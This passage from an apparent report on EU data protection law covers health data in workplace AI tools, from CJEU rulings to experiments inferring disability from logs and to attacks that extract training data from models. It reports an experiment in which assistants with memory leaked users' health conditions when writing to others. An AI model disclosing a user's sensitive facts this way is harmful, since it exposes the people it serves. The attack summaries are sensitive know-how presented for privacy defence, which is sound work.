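*Lindenapotheke* went further by accepting inferences about health that are only probable. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and a rival pharmacist sued him for failing to get customers' consent to the use of their health data. The buyer of such a medicine may be shopping for someone else. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the independent advice that the Court receives before it rules, Szpunar (2024) thought the conclusions one could draw from such orders were too hypothetical to make them health data. The CJEU (2024) disagreed because an order links a medicine and its therapeutic uses to an identifiable person. It is enough that the medicine is intended for the customer with "a certain degree of probability". If the medicine is for an identifiable relative, the order may reveal the relative's health instead.

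An internal catalogue of workplace equipment can create the same link. For example, an order for a braille display, delivered to a named worker's desk, connects that worker to the product and its use. The Court also held that national law may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches, so in some countries a competitor may sue a careless software vendor before a regulator acts.

### What *NADA Austria* changed

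*Lindenapotheke* left the limits of health data unclear. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026) in *NADA Austria*, delivered on 14 July, clarifies at least some of them. Austrian sports bodies had banned four athletes for doping, some for a fixed period and some for life. The national anti-doping agency has to publish each athlete's name, sport, violation and ban on its website. A separate legal committee issues press releases, which also name the drug.

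The Court repeated its broad test, under which data concern health if they can reveal someone's past, present or future health status through "collation or deduction", but applied it more sparingly than before. A published notice of a ban that does not name the drug is in principle not health data, because nothing in it connects the broken rule to the athlete's health. Even the name of a prohibited substance in an athlete's body is "generally insufficient" to reveal anything about health. But the name or category of the substance can become health data when combined with other information about that person. The Court's example is an athlete who takes a banned drug for a medical condition and never applied for the exemption that would have allowed it. The Austrian court must check, in light of all the circumstances, whether the press releases contain health data.

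ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), a practitioners' summary, leaves out the point about the bare name of a drug and advises organisations not to name substances at all. The advice is prudent, but it makes the judgment look stricter than it is. ICTRecht also suggests asking what an average reader could deduce. That may prove a workable standard, but the Court did not adopt it.

An online order for medicine reveals something about health while a banned drug in an athlete's bloodstream generally does not, most likely because people usually buy medicine when somebody is unwell, whereas athletes usually take banned drugs to win. The Court did not give this explanation, but in *Lindenapotheke* it relied on the medicine's therapeutic uses. If this reading is right, the test for a workplace record is whether health is its natural explanation, either on its own or combined with other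 available information about the worker.

An absence record that says only "Absent on 12 March" does not by itself reveal health data, since the worker could have been on holiday or at a training course. A record that says "sick leave" does. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court treated a web page as containing health data because it mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. A sickness code likewise reveals that someone is unwell, even without a diagnosis. Unlabelled absences can also reveal health data when combined with other records. If a worker is away every second Thursday and her calendar gives the address of a dialysis clinic, the two records together point to dialysis treatment. The team calendar should therefore read "away", and only the few people who run sick pay should have access to the sickness code.

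Accessibility settings vary more in how much they reveal about a worker's health. Many people with good eyesight enlarge text, and many with good hearing turn on captions, so neither setting alone should normally count as health data. Using a screen reader suggests a visual impairment much more strongly. A profile that combines several settings with equipment orders may reveal more than any one of them. The employer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the settings on the worker's device and out of the usage logs.

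If only disabled workers may use an accommodation request form, any request reveals a disability, whatever it contains. If anyone may use the form, including parents, a request such as "needs written instructions" reveals much less, which makes the open form the better design. Article 9 can still apply to an open form, because some workers will write a diagnosis in the text box, which brings in the rule on mixed datasets. The employer can usually rely on the employment-law exception to arrange adjustments anyway, so it loses little by treating every request as health data.

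Data that fall outside Article 9 still need care. The CJEU found that publishing an athlete's doping ban seriously interferes with the athlete's privacy even when the notice names no drug, because it invites disapproval, anyone can read it, and copies survive on other sites. The authorities may not keep the name online after the ban ends, and for very long bans they should generally remove it well before then, once the athlete is too old to compete. They must also be free to weigh the circumstances of an individual case before publishing. These limits concern publication on the open internet, but they rest partly on data minimisation, which binds every employer. Only those who plan the shifts should see a list of people with flexible hours, and the employer should delete each entry when the arrangement ends.

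### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

Many lawyers think the Court has gone too far. *The handling of sensitive data in online shops as a consequence of the case law*, a commentary by the law firm HÄRTING, calls the Court's interpretation of Article 9 "extremely broad". The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch complains that in *Lindenapotheke* the Court used the aim of a "high level of protection" as an all-purpose argument.

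The objection is serious. With enough other information, almost any record can reveal something about health, such as a canteen order, a desk near the lift, or typing speed, from which experiments have tried to infer disability. If all these records were health data, an employer could no longer rely on its legitimate interests and would need explicit consent or a specific law for some of its most routine processing. It would probably respond by asking staff to consent to everything or by ignoring the rule, and would then handle diagnoses no more carefully than routine records.

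But a worker whose manager guesses from her calendar that she has epilepsy is no better off than one whose manager learns it from a medical file. A narrow definition of health data would also reward the systems that cause most concern, which infer a condition without asking about it. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, an academic commentary on *Lindenapotheke*, describes the ruling as a noteworthy advance in protection.

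In *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*, the Court held that the controller's aim is irrelevant to whether data fall into a special category, such as health data. This rules out, as a general limit, the proposal that data count as health data only if the controller uses them to find out about health. The EDPB took roughly that view in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, under which footage of someone in a wheelchair is not in itself special-category data but becomes so if the controller uses it to deduce such data. An intent test would be convenient for employers, whose cameras and door logs record disabled people all day for other reasons. Intent still matters for other purposes, such as deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, and the ban in the Platform Work Directive depends on it.

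Context is a better basis for classification. In *NADA Austria* the Court made how data are classified depend on the other information about the person and on all the circumstances. Advocate General Rantos had proposed a similar test in the Facebook case. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-252/21 Meta Platforms and Others*, he would have asked whether the data, alone or aggregated, allow profiling by sensitive characteristics. But context changes, so somebody has to reconsider the classification whenever the employer connects one system to another. A shift pattern that reveals nothing in the rota system, for example, may reveal a great deal once that system is connected to occupational health bookings. The Court has also not settled whose knowledge counts. For an internal file, it would make sense to look at what the employer holds or could reasonably obtain.

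The third candidate is likelihood, which is awkward to apply, as two invented examples show. Suppose 17 of the 2,000 staff use a screen reader, of whom 15 (88%) have severe sight loss and two are testing software. Using a screen reader surely reveals something about health. Now suppose 100 of the 2,000 staff have a certain condition, and that 60 of them use a particular display setting, as do 190 of the other 1,900. Of the setting's 250 users, 24% have the condition, compared with 5% of all staff. Users of the setting are therefore almost five times as likely as staff overall to have the condition, yet most of them do not have it.

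*Lindenapotheke* shows that data can count as health data without certainty about a person's health, but *NADA Austria* shows that a faint possibility is not enough. The Court has set no percentage, and probably should not, because it has also held that wrong information is protected. If a manager passes over all 250 users of the display setting, the 190 without the condition are harmed too. A minimum likelihood is defensible for records that are only stored, but once software produces a score such as "probable chronic illness", the score is health data even if it is wrong for three people in four.

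### Staff data

*ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* concerned a body that was both a medical assessor and an employer. The medical service of the health insurers in North Rhine, Germany, writes reports on whether insured people are fit to work. One of its IT staff had been on sick leave since November 2017. According to FGvW's *Labor law protection of employee data*, his insurer commissioned a report on him from the service in June 2018, and a doctor in its "Special Cases" unit phoned the doctor treating him and included the diagnosis in the report. He found out from his own doctor and asked a colleague in the IT department to photograph the report. He then sued for damages. According to datenrecht.ch, he argued that a different medical service should have assessed him and that the archive was not secure enough.

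In December 2023 the Court held that the occupational medicine exception in Article 9(2)(h) can cover such an assessment. The employer may carry it out itself if it acts as a medical service, not as the employer, and meets the secrecy conditions. Taylor Wessing's *Analysis of the ECJ ruling C-667/21 of 21 December 2023* (2023) stresses that the Court refused to add unwritten conditions to the exception, such as a neutral third party. The Court also found no general duty in Article 9(3) to keep the file from every colleague, but national law may impose one, and the ordinary duties of security and confidentiality still apply. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed the man's claim in June 2024.

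The ruling is somewhat reassuring for employers with an in-house medical unit, but the case also shows the risk of administrator access, because a colleague in IT could open the report. An employer can give the medical unit its own encryption keys and record every access, including by technical staff. It might also send IT employees' files to an outside doctor, although the Court does not require this.

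*K GmbH* (2024) arose from a software migration. A German company kept staff data in SAP, and its corporate group planned to move to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. To test Workday, the company copied real employee data to a server of its American parent. A works agreement, negotiated with the works council, allowed it to transfer certain details, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses, tax numbers and marital status. The chair of the works council sued.

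The company could hardly rely on the agreement for data it didn't cover, but the German court also asked how closely it could review the agreement itself. The Court of Justice ruled that an agreement under Article 88 must comply with the rest of the GDPR, including the principles in Article 5 and the conditions in Articles 6 and 9. Employers and works councils know their workplace well and have some discretion over what is necessary, but a court can fully review what they agree. In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the man €200 for losing control of his data. The sum is small, but the same claim from 2,000 colleagues could cost the company another €400,000.

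When an employer introduces an adjustments tool, a works council's signature is useful evidence of fairness but does not replace a necessity test. The migration script should list the permitted fields and reject all others. It is better still to test the tool with records of invented workers, which will expose most faults in a form or an access rule. If the last few faults appear only with real data, a few volunteers' records may be enough.

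### Limits by time and type

In *Schrems v Meta*, decided on 4 October 2024, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had received advertisements aimed at gay men, objected to Facebook's use of data about him from inside and outside the platform to target advertising. The Court held that data minimisation forbids a platform to aggregate and analyse, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it has obtained, without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling is directly relevant to modern personnel software, which tends to gather all data in one place so that managers can later look for patterns.

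The Court named no maximum period, and advertising differs from managing staff, but the Court was interpreting Article 5(1)(c), which applies to every controller. An analytics system that holds all personnel data indefinitely also sets no time limit and doesn't distinguish between types of data. The employer needs a separate rule for each type. It might keep a record of the captions a worker uses while she needs them, delete her explanation a month after the decision, and never feed either into a performance model. A single seven-year retention period for "HR data" would be simpler to run and would set a time limit, but it would still treat all types of data the same.

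Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to personalise advertising. A worker who talks about her autism at a company diversity event has likewise not agreed to let her employer search her messages for signs of it.

### Pseudonymised data and the outside vendor

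The September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* affects whether an employer can avoid some of these duties by removing names before it sends data to an AI vendor. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had consulted shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the names on their comments with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte for analysis. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

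The Court held that a person's opinion is personal data about its author, and that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. They remain personal for whoever holds the key, but may not be for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people concerned. The duty to inform people arises when the controller collects the data, so it has to be judged from the controller's side. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands. The case fell under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

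Suppose the employer replaces the names on its 600 accommodation requests with codes and sends them to a vendor that will train a model on them. The employer still has the key to the codes, so it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to send the requests. It also has to tell workers who will receive their requests when it collects them. If it only decides to use the vendor three years later, it has to inform the workers before the new use.

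The vendor's position depends on what else it has.

| What the vendor receives | Can it identify a worker? | Likely status for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Coded requests, while it also hosts the staff logins | Yes, by matching times and accounts | Personal data |
| Coded requests in the workers' own words, with no other access | Often, from details in the text | Personal data, unless the employer removes those details |
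| Entries such as "office job, needs written instructions", pooled from 40 employers | Hardly ever | Probably not personal data |

Most vendors of workplace software are in the first row, because they both train the model and run the live system. A contract clause forbidding them to look people up does not put them in Deloitte's position. A vendor would be in the third row only if the employer turned the text into short categories itself and kept the vendor's support engineers away from the originals. Even then, a rare need can identify someone, since "needs a tactile map of the building" may describe one person in a city.

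Whether the entries are personal data can also change later. If the vendor passes them to somebody who can identify the workers, they are personal data for that recipient. The employer is one such recipient. For example, if the vendor returns a trained model that repeats a distinctive phrase from one of the requests, a manager may recognise who wrote it.

Under the ruling, a vendor for which the data are anonymous may not be a processor, and could argue that the GDPR does not restrict what it does with the data. The employer should still sign a processing contract that forbids reidentification and further use. The data omnibus may change the definition of personal data, but its wording on pseudonymised data is still in dispute.

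## Experiments on what behaviour logs and trained models reveal

Whether a typing log contains health data depends partly on what someone could deduce from it. Researchers have measured what such logs reveal about health for about a decade, mostly hoping to detect diseases early. Employers hold much of the same data, because security software, helpdesk tools and video meetings record how people type, move a mouse and speak.

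### Mouse movements, typing and Twitter profiles

Parkinson's disease disturbs fine movement, so much of the early work looked for signs of it in how people use computers. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson’s disease*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016) asked 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it to copy out a folk tale, which took about 14 minutes. Their software recorded only how long each key stayed down, typically about a tenth of a second, and not the text. It correctly identified 71% of the people with Parkinson's (sensitivity) and 84% of those without it (specificity). An employer that removes the typed words from a keystroke log therefore hasn't removed the health information, and few people could disguise such a brief movement.

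Giancardo and colleagues excluded people who had sleep disorders, took sedatives or had other problems with their arms or hands, but any large office employs some of these people. The same group had earlier found that 14 healthy volunteers held keys differently just after being woken abruptly, so a detector might well mistake the parent of a newborn for a patient.

White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, analysed 18 months of US search logs from Microsoft's Bing. Of 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's, 703 had also typed a statement such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons". The study used a model to identify these 703 from signs such as repeated searches and small back-and-forth movements of the cursor. When set to wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, the model found 42% of them. A typed statement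 is weaker evidence than a medical record, but the signals came from logs that Bing already kept to improve its search results.

Longer logs revealed more. With 18 months of data, the model ranked a random member of the 703 above a random other user 94% of the time, compared with 86% for 12 months and 82% for six. The storage limitation principle already requires an employer to delete old activity logs. These figures suggest that deletion also makes the remaining logs less revealing, though six months of data was still informative.

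Someone's blindness can be inferred from what they don't do, such as post pictures. Morris, Zolyomi and colleagues (2016), in *With most of it being pictures now, I rarely use it*, surveyed 132 blind Twitter users and compared six months of tweets from 116 blind and 116 sighted people. Under 5% of the blind users' tweets contained pictures or other media, compared with 23% of the sighted users', and many blind users had never replaced the default profile photo. A simple statistical model using such features distinguished the two groups with 90.5% accuracy. A missing photo in a staff directory is a similar clue. Morris (2020), in *AI and Accessibility*, warned that advertisers could use such inferences to keep job adverts away from disabled people.

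Newer tests for Parkinson's have better reported results, but most require people to perform set tasks. In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) had 251 people trace lines with a mouse and press keys. Their best model detected 86% of the Parkinson's group and classified 92% of the rest as not having the disease. However, they tested it on only about 75 people, and 26 of the 99 people in the Parkinson's group only suspected that they had the disease. The model also labelled Windows users as having Parkinson's about half as often as Mac users. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in how many users of each system had the disease, but changing a worker's computer should not change whether the model labels her as having Parkinson's.

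Video carries similar information. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* describes a webcam tool, built and tested with 1,865 people, that analyses how someone smiles, taps their fingers and reads out a sentence. It detected 83–87% of people with Parkinson's and correctly ruled it out in 71–78% of those without it. A recorded job interview also captures the face and voice, but not the finger-tapping.

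The study closest to ordinary office logging is *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, which uses key timings that a background program recorded during everyday use of Windows computers. Day-to-day variation in key-hold times was associated with how much people said Parkinson's affected them. This group-level association does not show that key-hold times can reliably assess an individual.

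For depression, which is far more common among people of working age, the evidence is mixed. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of calls, texts, screen time, app use and typing. No single feature, such as the number of calls or the interval between keystrokes, was consistently associated with depression in the same direction. A wellbeing dashboard that treats late-night screen use as a sign of depression therefore has little support. A model that combines many features may do better, but would be harder for its users to check.

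### Health conditions in ordinary text

Language models have made such deductions much easier. A manager can paste a worker's messages into a chatbot and ask for one, whereas earlier methods required collecting records from patients and training a detector. *Position* (2025), a survey of privacy research on language models, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with deducing personal attributes indirectly.

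Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a single conversation reveals about a person. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat about feeling low, while another played the chatbot. They told the first model to treat personal details as private. A model given only the transcript correctly identified the person's mental health conditions on its first guess in 92.5% of the conversations.

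That figure is probably too high for real life. Two thirds of the profiles came from people with moderate or serious distress, so guessing a mental health condition for everyone might have worked quite well. The simulated people disclosed about as much overall as real clients do in counselling, but more of it concerned their mental health. Evidence about mental health conditions appeared in 98% of their chats, compared with 58% of a set of real counselling transcripts. Physical conditions rarely came up. But longer chats revealed only slightly more than short ones, so an employer can't assume a brief exchange with an office assistant is harmless.

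Assistants with memory may also reveal sensitive facts about users when writing to other people on their behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five current models the memories of ten invented people. Some of the memories pointed to one of ten sensitive facts, six of them about health, such as type 1 diabetes, insomnia or gout. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals, travel and a meeting, and another model tried to guess the sensitive fact from the reply alone. Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive memories.

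When instructed not to overshare, three of the five models almost never named the sensitive fact. The guesser's first choice was still right in 13% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. A case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away, and the researchers subtracted the guesses that succeeded without the sensitive memories. The revealing replies included requests for things like blackout curtains in a quiet room or a fridge for medication.

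These are functional needs, which an employer can often record instead of a diagnosis. The experiment suggests that a need can still disclose the diagnosis if it is unusual or is given with a reason. Huang and colleagues recommend asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning the medication. Deleting the name of the condition from the assistant's memory hardly changed the rate, which for one model was 20.6% without the name and 21.0% with it. It would probably help more to keep irrelevant memories out of the task, or to show the worker a risky draft before the assistant sends it.

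Software that strips names out of text has the same limitation. It removes what someone states outright, but according to *Beyond PII* (2025), it does little to prevent inferences from the remaining text.

### Why most flagged workers would not have the condition

Suppose a vendor offers the employer with 2,000 staff a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, roughly as good as the best of the Parkinson's tests. If 1% of staff, or 20 people, have the condition, the detector flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 198 of the other 1,980, or 10%. Only about 8% of the 216 workers it flags have the condition. This share depends heavily on how common the condition is.

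| Share of staff with the condition | Workers with it | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flagged workers who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | About 2 | About 200 | About 1% |
| 1% | 20 | 18 | 198 | About 8% |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 180 | 50% |

Parkinson's probably belongs in the top row. White and colleagues put the number of cases at 7 to 10 million worldwide, roughly 0.1% of the population, and many of these people have retired. Known cases were much rarer in the Bing logs. At its strictest setting, the model flagged about 243 of the 703 known cases and 0.1% of the other users, which was about 31,300 people. Fewer than 1% of those it flagged were therefore known cases. The true share with Parkinson's was probably a little higher, since some of the other users must have had the disease without typing a sentence about it.

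Published accuracy figures tend to obscure this, because studies include a much higher proportion of patients than an ordinary workplace would. In the study by Tumpa and colleagues, nearly 40% of the participants were in the Parkinson's group. An employer reading a vendor's brochure should ask what share of flagged people would have the condition in a workforce like its own.

The base-rate objection is weaker for detectors of common conditions, as the bottom row shows. But a correct flag can do as much harm as a wrong one, because it exposes somebody who chose not to disclose a condition or didn't know they had it. A more accurate detector would mislabel fewer workers but expose more of those who have the condition. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government, warns that a system able to detect a disability could also track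 how it progresses, possibly before the person learns of a diagnosis.

### What attacks recover from a trained model

Trained models can also leak information, which matters if the employer's 600 accommodation requests become training data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites many of the experiments on such leaks.

Membership inference attacks try to identify which records a model was trained on, relying on the model usually fitting those records better than new ones. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues tested this on a model trained on Texas hospital records. About two thirds of the records their attack identified as training data were in the training set, compared with the half expected from guessing. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that such averages can mislead, because an attack is serious if it identifies even a few people with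 near certainty. On a standard set of images, their method recognised 28% of the training examples while misidentifying only one in a thousand of the other images. The most exposed records tend to be unusual ones, which among accommodation requests would probably belong to people with rare conditions or needs.

It is harder to tell whether a particular text was used to train a large language model, because these models train on an enormous amount of text and process most of it only a few times. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained models with up to about a billion parameters to test very strong attacks of this kind. The attacks did better than guessing, but in realistic settings they ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time. Someone trying to find out whether a worker's blog post had helped train a commercial chatbot would usually fail. A small model trained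 repeatedly on the same 600 requests is much more vulnerable to such attacks.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2014 that someone with basic details about a patient and access to a model for setting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, could predict the patient's genetic markers better than by guessing. Part of that success comes from the general relationship the model has learned between genes and dosage, rather than from leakage of training records. An attacker can therefore make the same kind of prediction about patients who were never in the training data, just as the Bing model could flag people it had never trained on.

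Model inversion produces a typical input for one of the model's categories. The result is often a blurred average of many people, but in a face recognition system each category is one person. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from such a system, and other people could often match them to the right photograph. A workplace adjustments model would have a similar weakness if only one worker had received a particular adjustment.

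Data extraction recovers training text word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and obtained more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT, some of which contained people's contact details. Text that is repeated in the training data is much easier to extract. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model generates passages about 1,000 times as often when they appear ten times in its training data as when they appear once.

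A worker may describe her condition only once, but her message can end up in the main database, three forwarded emails, a helpdesk ticket and an error log. A vendor that trains on an export of all of these repeats her message in the training data. Removing duplicates before training takes little effort, and the vendor should do it whatever other protection it uses.

### What the defences leave exposed

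Federated learning leaves the training data where they are. Each laptop, or each employer, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them without receiving the requests themselves. But Staab and colleagues note that a curious operator can reconstruct complete training examples from these changes, and the finished model can leak training data like any other. Developers therefore often add differential privacy and encryption that hides individual contributions.

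Averaging also disadvantages users whose data is unusual. If one laptop in 500 belongs to someone with a speech impairment, her recordings will barely affect a shared dictation model. A personalised version that adapts to her voice may work better, but it would require more computing on her device and weaken privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. The training algorithm adds random noise, so that someone who sees the finished model can't be sure whether a given record went into it. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in a single row, and for any set of possible results O,

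Pr(A(X) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(X′) ∈ O) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance on top. Lower values mean stronger protection.

If δ = 0 and ε = 1, anything a manager observes in the model is at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely with a colleague's request in the training set as without it. If she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the request was included, her odds of 1 to 1 can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. If she starts at 1%, she cannot get above about 2.7%. With ε = 8, a value that developers do use, the same calculation allows a rise from 50% to 99.97%. Real attacks may fall well short of that limit, but a vendor that advertises differential privacy without stating ε guarantees very little.

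The definition also applies to single rows, and one person can have several. A worker with a fluctuating condition may have made three requests. For her, ε = 1 per request becomes ε = 3, which allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 95%. The vendor should treat all of one person's requests as a single row.

In its usual form, differential privacy covers only the finished model, so it doesn't protect a worker from an employer that trains its own. Her device could add the noise before it sends any data, but Staab and colleagues report that this typically makes the model much worse. Neither version prevents a model from being used to infer things about new people. A model trained under strict differential privacy could still learn that a trembling cursor suggests Parkinson's, and then flag a worker whose data it never trained on.

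Accuracy tends to fall more for small groups, because noise that hides one person's record also obscures patterns that only a few people share. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups already underrepresented in the data. That is worrying for speech recognition, which Morris notes already works poorly for people with a deaf accent or dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) because the training data include so few of them.

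Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2024. They trained models to detect speech disorders on 200 hours of recordings of 2,839 German speakers, and differential privacy reduced accuracy by at most 3.85%. Without it, they could reconstruct identifiable speech samples. But their recordings came from a collection built to study speech disorders. Disordered speech is rare in the data for a general dictation system, so the loss of accuracy there could well be larger. Differential privacy also requires more data to reach a given accuracy, which conflicts with data minimisation.

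Synthetic data are artificial records that a generative model produces after training on real ones, so somebody still has to collect real records first. Staab and colleagues note that synthetic data carry no formal privacy guarantee unless the developer also uses differential privacy, and that the generator is more likely to memorise records when it has few to train on. Six hundred requests is very few, and the generator may leave out a rare need or produce something close to the only real example of it.

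Invented data can also be stereotyped. Morris describes a collection of phrases meant to improve devices that produce speech for people who can't speak. Researchers had asked online workers to imagine what they would say if they were disabled, and got many sentences like "Can I have some water please?", although actual users of these devices also want to talk about their hobbies.

Older methods of anonymising tables have the same difficulty with small groups. Under k-anonymity, each record must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5 and only three people in the data use a braille display, the publisher has to put them in a broader category or delete their records.

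Unlearning aims to remove a record's influence from a model trained on it. The reliable method is to delete the record and retrain the model, which is easy for a small model but extremely expensive for a large one. Faster methods adjust the existing model, but they may only suppress the information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after unlearning with methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful, language models retained on average 21% of the information that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83% after a common form of compression that saves memory. Unlearning can also make a model less accurate for small groups. If two of the five people with dysarthria in a training set withdraw their recordings, dictation may get worse for the other three.

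### When a model counts as anonymous

For the EDPB to consider a model anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from it or obtain the data by querying it, deliberately or by accident, must be insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The test applies to every person whose data went into training, so a low average success rate for attacks isn't enough. A model that protects 597 of the 600 requests and exposes three still fails. Applying the test to each person fits the experimental evidence well, since the three exposed requests are likely to be the most unusual.

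A developer that claims its model is anonymous should be able to document how it limited personal data in training, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and who tested the model against which attacks. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need different testing from a public one. But limiting access to employees does little to protect disability information, because a worker may want to keep it from colleagues in particular.

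Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as a generative model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. A worker with motor neurone disease might use one to keep speaking in meetings in something like her own voice. The model would contain her personal data, so the employer would have to secure it and eventually delete it.

By contrast, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and that the model's parameters record only how these relate to one another. On this view, a company that merely stores a language model isn't processing personal data, and a worker's rights of access and erasure apply to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training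 text from models, but thought that such attacks could require disproportionate effort.

The Hamburg authority is right that nobody can open a language model and look up a worker's entry, and the modest results of Hayes and colleagues are consistent with its argument. The EDPB responded five months later that parameters can absorb personal data, and that encoded information can still relate to a person even when the link isn't apparent. The extraction experiments support the EDPB, because spending two hundred dollars is not a disproportionate effort, and text that a model reproduces word for word must have been in it in some form. The EDPB also expects national authorities to take the utmost account of its opinion.

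The disagreement matters less for the adjustments tool because the Hamburg paper is about large language models. A small model fitted to 600 requests lacks the vast training set that makes those models hard to attack. The employer should assume that such a model contains personal data unless thorough tests suggest otherwise. Workers' requests and the logs that hold them are personal data on either view.

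The two views lead to different results when a worker asks the employer to erase her data. On the Hamburg view, the employer can delete her request and the logs, and filter the model's output. If the model is not anonymous, the employer may have to retrain it without her data. Retraining on 600 short texts should take less than a day.

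## Experiments on how little data a model needs

No attack on a model or a log can recover data that the employer never collected. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary, but a vendor can test its product against that limit only if it is expressed as a quantity. Since about 2020, computer scientists have tried to quantify that limit by giving models less data and measuring how much worse they perform. They mostly used public datasets on subjects such as employment, film ratings and bank marketing. None of the studies below used requests for workplace adjustments, so they are better evidence about the methods than about how much data an adjustments tool needs.

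### Fewer records, fewer details or altered data

The employer's 600 accommodation requests could form a table with one row per request and one column per attribute, such as job type or working hours. In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues call removing rows horizontal minimisation. If the vendor trains on only 300 requests, the workers who made the other 300 are safer, but those whose requests remain are as exposed as before. Removing rows also doesn't help once the model is in use, because it needs a worker's request to suggest anything to her.

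Vertical minimisation reduces what each row contains. The employer can drop a column, replace exact values with broader ones, or add random errors. An earlier paper from the same group, *From Principle to Practice* (2023), by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, gives two examples from tax authorities. Norway's used only 30 of 500 available variables to detect errors in tax returns. Another was fined €2.75 million over a fraud model for childcare benefits that used applicants' citizenship, when knowing whether they were residents would have worked as well.

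Transformative minimisation turns data into a form that people cannot read, such as encrypted text or an embedding (a list of numbers that a model computes from a text). Another program may still be able to extract a diagnosis from an embedding, so making data unreadable to people is not enough to protect it.

Reducing data protects the worker from her employer as well as from others only if it happens on her own device, before she sends anything. Federated learning reduces data on the device, while differential privacy in its usual form acts only after collection. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of published systems, found that developers minimise data mostly by processing them locally and controlling what leaves the device, and less by cleaning them up later. Local minimisation can be as simple as a paper form with broad tick-boxes.

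### The tolerance formula

Most of the experiments are versions of one problem, which is to find the least revealing data on which a model still works almost as well as it does on the full data. In symbols:

minimise R(g) subject to L(g) ≤ L(full) + α

Here g is a rule for reducing the data, such as "replace exact age with an age band", and R(g) measures how much the reduced data reveal. The loss L measures how wrong the model's predictions are on average. L(full) is the loss with all the data, and L(g) is the loss after the reduction. The tolerance α is the largest increase in loss that the developer will accept. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases with the full data and α is one percentage point, every reduction that keeps the error rate at or below 11% is acceptable. The developer should then choose the least revealing of these.

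Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, give a version that decides separately about every entry in the table:

minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂; X, Y) − J(θ₀; X, Y) ≤ α

where θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the adjustments tool |
|---|---|---|
| X, xᵢ | The full table of n rows and p columns, and its row i | 600 requests with, say, ten attributes each |
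| Y, yᵢ | The right answers, and the answer for row i | The adjustment that worked for each worker |
| B, Bᵢ | A table of the same size, with a 1 for each entry kept and a blank for each entry removed, and its row i | The employer's decision on every entry |
| ‖B‖₁ | The number of 1s in B | How many of the 6,000 entries the employer keeps |
| ⊙ | Entry-by-entry multiplication, which blanks out the removed entries | The request after reduction |
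| f, θ | The model and its parameters | The model that suggests adjustments |
| θ₀, θ̂ | The parameters after training on the full data and on the reduced data | Two versions of the model to compare |
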